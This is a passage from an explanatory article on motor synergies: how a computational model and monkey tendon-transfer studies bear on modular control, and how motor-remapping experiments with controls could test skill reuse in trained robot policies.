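change in W = −η_W Ĥᵀe cᵀ

Ĥ is the model's estimate of H, the true effect of its muscles, and the model uses it to work out which muscles to blame for an error. It also improves this estimate by comparing the force it predicted, f̂, with the actual force, f:

change in Ĥ = −η_H (f̂ − f)mᵀ

Small additional terms reduce effort. The two rates η_Z and η_W allow recruitment and synergies to change at different speeds.

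The researchers simulated 16 bodies, each with ten muscles and five synergies, for the same number of trials as in the human experiment. When the model could change both recruitment and synergies, it learned incompatible surgeries much more slowly than compatible ones, and its original synergies came to describe its activity less well. When it could change only recruitment, its errors after incompatible surgeries did not fall.

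Surprisingly, these simulations used the same rate, 0.05, for synergies and recruitment. d'Avella and Pai had explained slow learning by assuming synergies are slow to change, but here the main obstacle was the model's outdated estimate of its own body, H. When Dal'Bello and colleagues gave the model the correct H straight after an incompatible surgery, it learned about as fast as after a compatible one, whereas its errors grew if it kept the old estimate.

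The four-muscle example suggests why the estimate is hard to correct. After the incompatible change, muscle 1 pulls right and up, while muscle 2 pulls right and down. The controller always contracts them equally, so it can measure only their combined force, (2, 0). Its original estimates for the two muscles added up to (1, 1). The update rule divides the correction equally between them, which changes the estimate for muscle 1 from (1, 0) to (1.5, −0.5) and for muscle 2 from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5). The new estimates add up to the right force, but their vertical directions are reversed, with muscle 1 pulling down and muscle 2 pulling up. To push up, the controller would contract muscle 2 more, which would make the error worse.

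Something similar seems to have happened in the full simulations. After an incompatible surgery, the model quickly got better at predicting the forces it produced, but not at producing the right ones. Random noise in the muscles helped, presumably because it occasionally made muscles that normally worked together act separately, which revealed what each one did. More time to explore may have helped the human participants for the same reason.

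Learning speed is therefore a less reliable test of modularity than the original prediction implied. A modular controller may show no difference in learning speed if it quickly discovers what its muscles do, and a controller without synergies might show a difference if it usually activates certain muscles together. The simulations all used synergies, so they can't be used to estimate how large the difference would be for a controller without synergies that also had to learn about its body.

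The fit to human data is also only qualitative. Dal'Bello and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose a combination that reproduced the slower learning and the larger change in muscle patterns. This shows that adjustable synergies can account for these results, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. The model's muscle patterns also changed less than people's. The researchers suggest that people may also use deliberate strategies, or have synergies that did not appear in the recordings. A stronger test would be to fit the model to each person's early trials and predict how quickly that person learned later.

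### Rerouted tendons in monkeys

Virtual surgeries last for one session, and participants know that the cursor is not their hand. In *Modeling neural adaptation to tendon transfer*, Kawakita and Gallego note that researchers have mostly studied adaptation to changes in the environment and know much less about adaptation to changes in the body.

*Multi-timescale neural adaptation underlying long-term musculoskeletal reorganization* describes a physical version of the experiment. Surgeons swapped the tendons of finger-bending and finger-straightening muscles in monkeys, so that each muscle now moved the fingers in the opposite direction. The synergies extracted from the monkeys' muscle activity stayed largely stable during recovery, but their timing changed. At first, each affected synergy became active when the other normally would. Later, the timing returned towards its original pattern,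 even though the tendons were still in their new positions.

The early swap looks like the adaptation expected after a compatible surgery, because the monkeys kept their old synergies and recruited them differently. The reversal is harder to explain, because returning to the old timing should have moved the fingers the wrong way if the exchanged muscles had still been producing most of the movement.

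A reviewer also asked how the monkeys' strategy could change so abruptly while their behaviour recovered smoothly. The researchers propose that two processes ran in parallel on different timescales, one of them gradual skill learning. The reviewer suggested that small changes in posture might instead have let wrist movements open and close the fingers. In that case, the monkeys may have recovered the grasp without solving the problem the surgery created.

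The study is evidence that muscle patterns can persist after a large change to the body. But it had no matched surgery that was incompatible with the existing synergies, so it is unclear whether stable synergies made recovery faster. The study also shows why recovered performance is a poor measure of what an agent has relearned. A robot arm with altered motors might likewise find a new way to open a door and leave its old grasping routine unused.

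### Remapping a robot's motors

The same design would be easy to set up for a trained policy. A researcher could insert a table T between the robot arm's commands and its motors, use the components extracted earlier to choose compatible and incompatible versions of T, and continue training. T should be invertible, meaning that the arm can still make every movement if given the right commands.

Networks have a way round this test that nervous systems may lack. In many policies, the last step multiplies the activity of the final hidden layer, h, by a table of weights, V:

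commands = Vh

If training changes V to T⁻¹V, the new table cancels the remapping and restores every movement exactly, without any change to earlier layers. This works for both compatible and incompatible remappings. There is no reason for V to learn more slowly than other weights unless the researcher slows it down. A policy could therefore contain well-separated skills and still show no difference between the two kinds of remapping.

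Controlling which weights can change would be more informative. If the researcher freezes the weights that supposedly contain the modules and trains the rest, the policy should recover from a compatible remapping but not an incompatible one. Unfreezing those weights should then let it recover from the incompatible remapping too. This tests what the policy can learn at all rather than how fast it learns, since differences in speed have many possible causes.

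The two remappings should also be alike in everything except compatibility:

- They should require similar changes in the commands for successful movements and cause a similar initial drop in performance. A task that fails completely gives a policy little reward to learn from.
- They should have similar effects on the low-variance components, because control-subspace inactivation showed that these can be essential.
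- New policies trained from random weights should learn equally quickly with either remapping. If they take longer with the incompatible one, then it is intrinsically harder and the old policy's modules are not the cause.
- The amount and type of exploration should be the same. Reinforcement learning often adds separate random noise to each command, which would help a policy discover new combinations of motors. Noise in the strengths of its components would keep it within the old ones.

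Berg and colleagues' walking policies would make a good positive control, since they could move only through 20 fixed synergies and should fail after an incompatible remapping. d'Avella and Pai's direct network is a simple negative control. Their simulation already compares networks with and without modules on compatible and incompatible changes, but the networks learned a single task from force errors instead of rewards, and the researchers supplied the modules. The MyoDex and Arnold experiments covered many tasks with learned skills, but they measured transfer by comparing pretrained policies with untrained ones, not compatible muscle changes with incompatible ones.

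Even a clear difference between remappings would show only that some parts of the policy are hard to change. To test reuse, the researcher would have to train the policy on one task and measure its performance on another. Suppose a remapping affects only the gripper's motors. The researcher retrains the policy on doors until it can open them again, then tests it on drawers without further training. If both tasks share a grasping routine, it should now work on drawers too, whereas a separate copy for drawers would still send the old commands.

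Performance on the drawer task could also recover because training had corrected the last layer, which every task uses. The researcher should freeze that layer and include a task that uses the gripper differently, such as pressing a button with closed fingers. If performance recovers on the drawer task but not the button task, training has probably changed something specific to grasping. If it recovers on both, the correction was more general.

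### Why fast transfer is not enough

A simpler and more common experiment is to train a policy on some tasks and measure how quickly it learns another. Arnold, for example, had a head start on its four held-out tasks. Fast learning is useful in practice, but it can have several causes other than skill reuse.

Shared perception can also speed up learning without a shared grasp. A policy that has learned to open doors can already find a handle in a camera image, estimate its distance and recognise when the gripper is touching it. It may therefore learn to open drawers in a fifth of the usual time even if it has to learn the grasp from scratch. To measure the effect of perception, researchers could pretrain another policy on the same images with a task that requires finding handles but not holding them, such as pointing at them. Only the door policy's advantage over the pointing policy in learning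 to open drawers would be evidence of a shared grasp.

The head start could also come from good initial weights. Training changes the size of the weights and how signals pass through the layers, which can make a network easier to train on any task. Researchers could test this by shuffling the pretrained weights within each layer, as Filan and colleagues did in their study of clusters. The shuffled network keeps the same weight values but loses its skills, so any remaining head start cannot come from grasping. Pretraining on an unrelated movement is a less drastic control because it preserves more of the network's organisation.

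A policy can also gain an advantage because it explores better. An untrained arm may flail for thousands of attempts before it first moves a drawer and receives a reward. A policy trained on doors will reach for the handle from the start, so it begins learning from rewards much sooner, even if it then develops a new grasp. Comparing how quickly the policies learn after their first few successes would remove part of this advantage, as would starting every attempt with the gripper already around the handle.

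Finally, training may adapt the door grasp into a separate one for drawers, much as Loeb's simulated arm built its second reach from its first. Transfer would be fast, but a later correction to one grasp might not affect the other.

A test after the policy has learned both tasks can detect this. The researcher could replace the drawer handles with fragile ones that need a gentler grip, train the policy on drawers alone, and then measure how hard it grips doors. If it also grips doors more gently, the two tasks still share something, much as training language models on Python changed the programs they wrote in other languages. The researcher should check that the arm has not just become weaker or more cautious in every task. If the grip on doors stays the same, the policy either has separate routines or can adjust a single routine for each handle. Reversing the experiment would not separate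 these possibilities, so the researcher would then have to change the parts of the network that control the grip.
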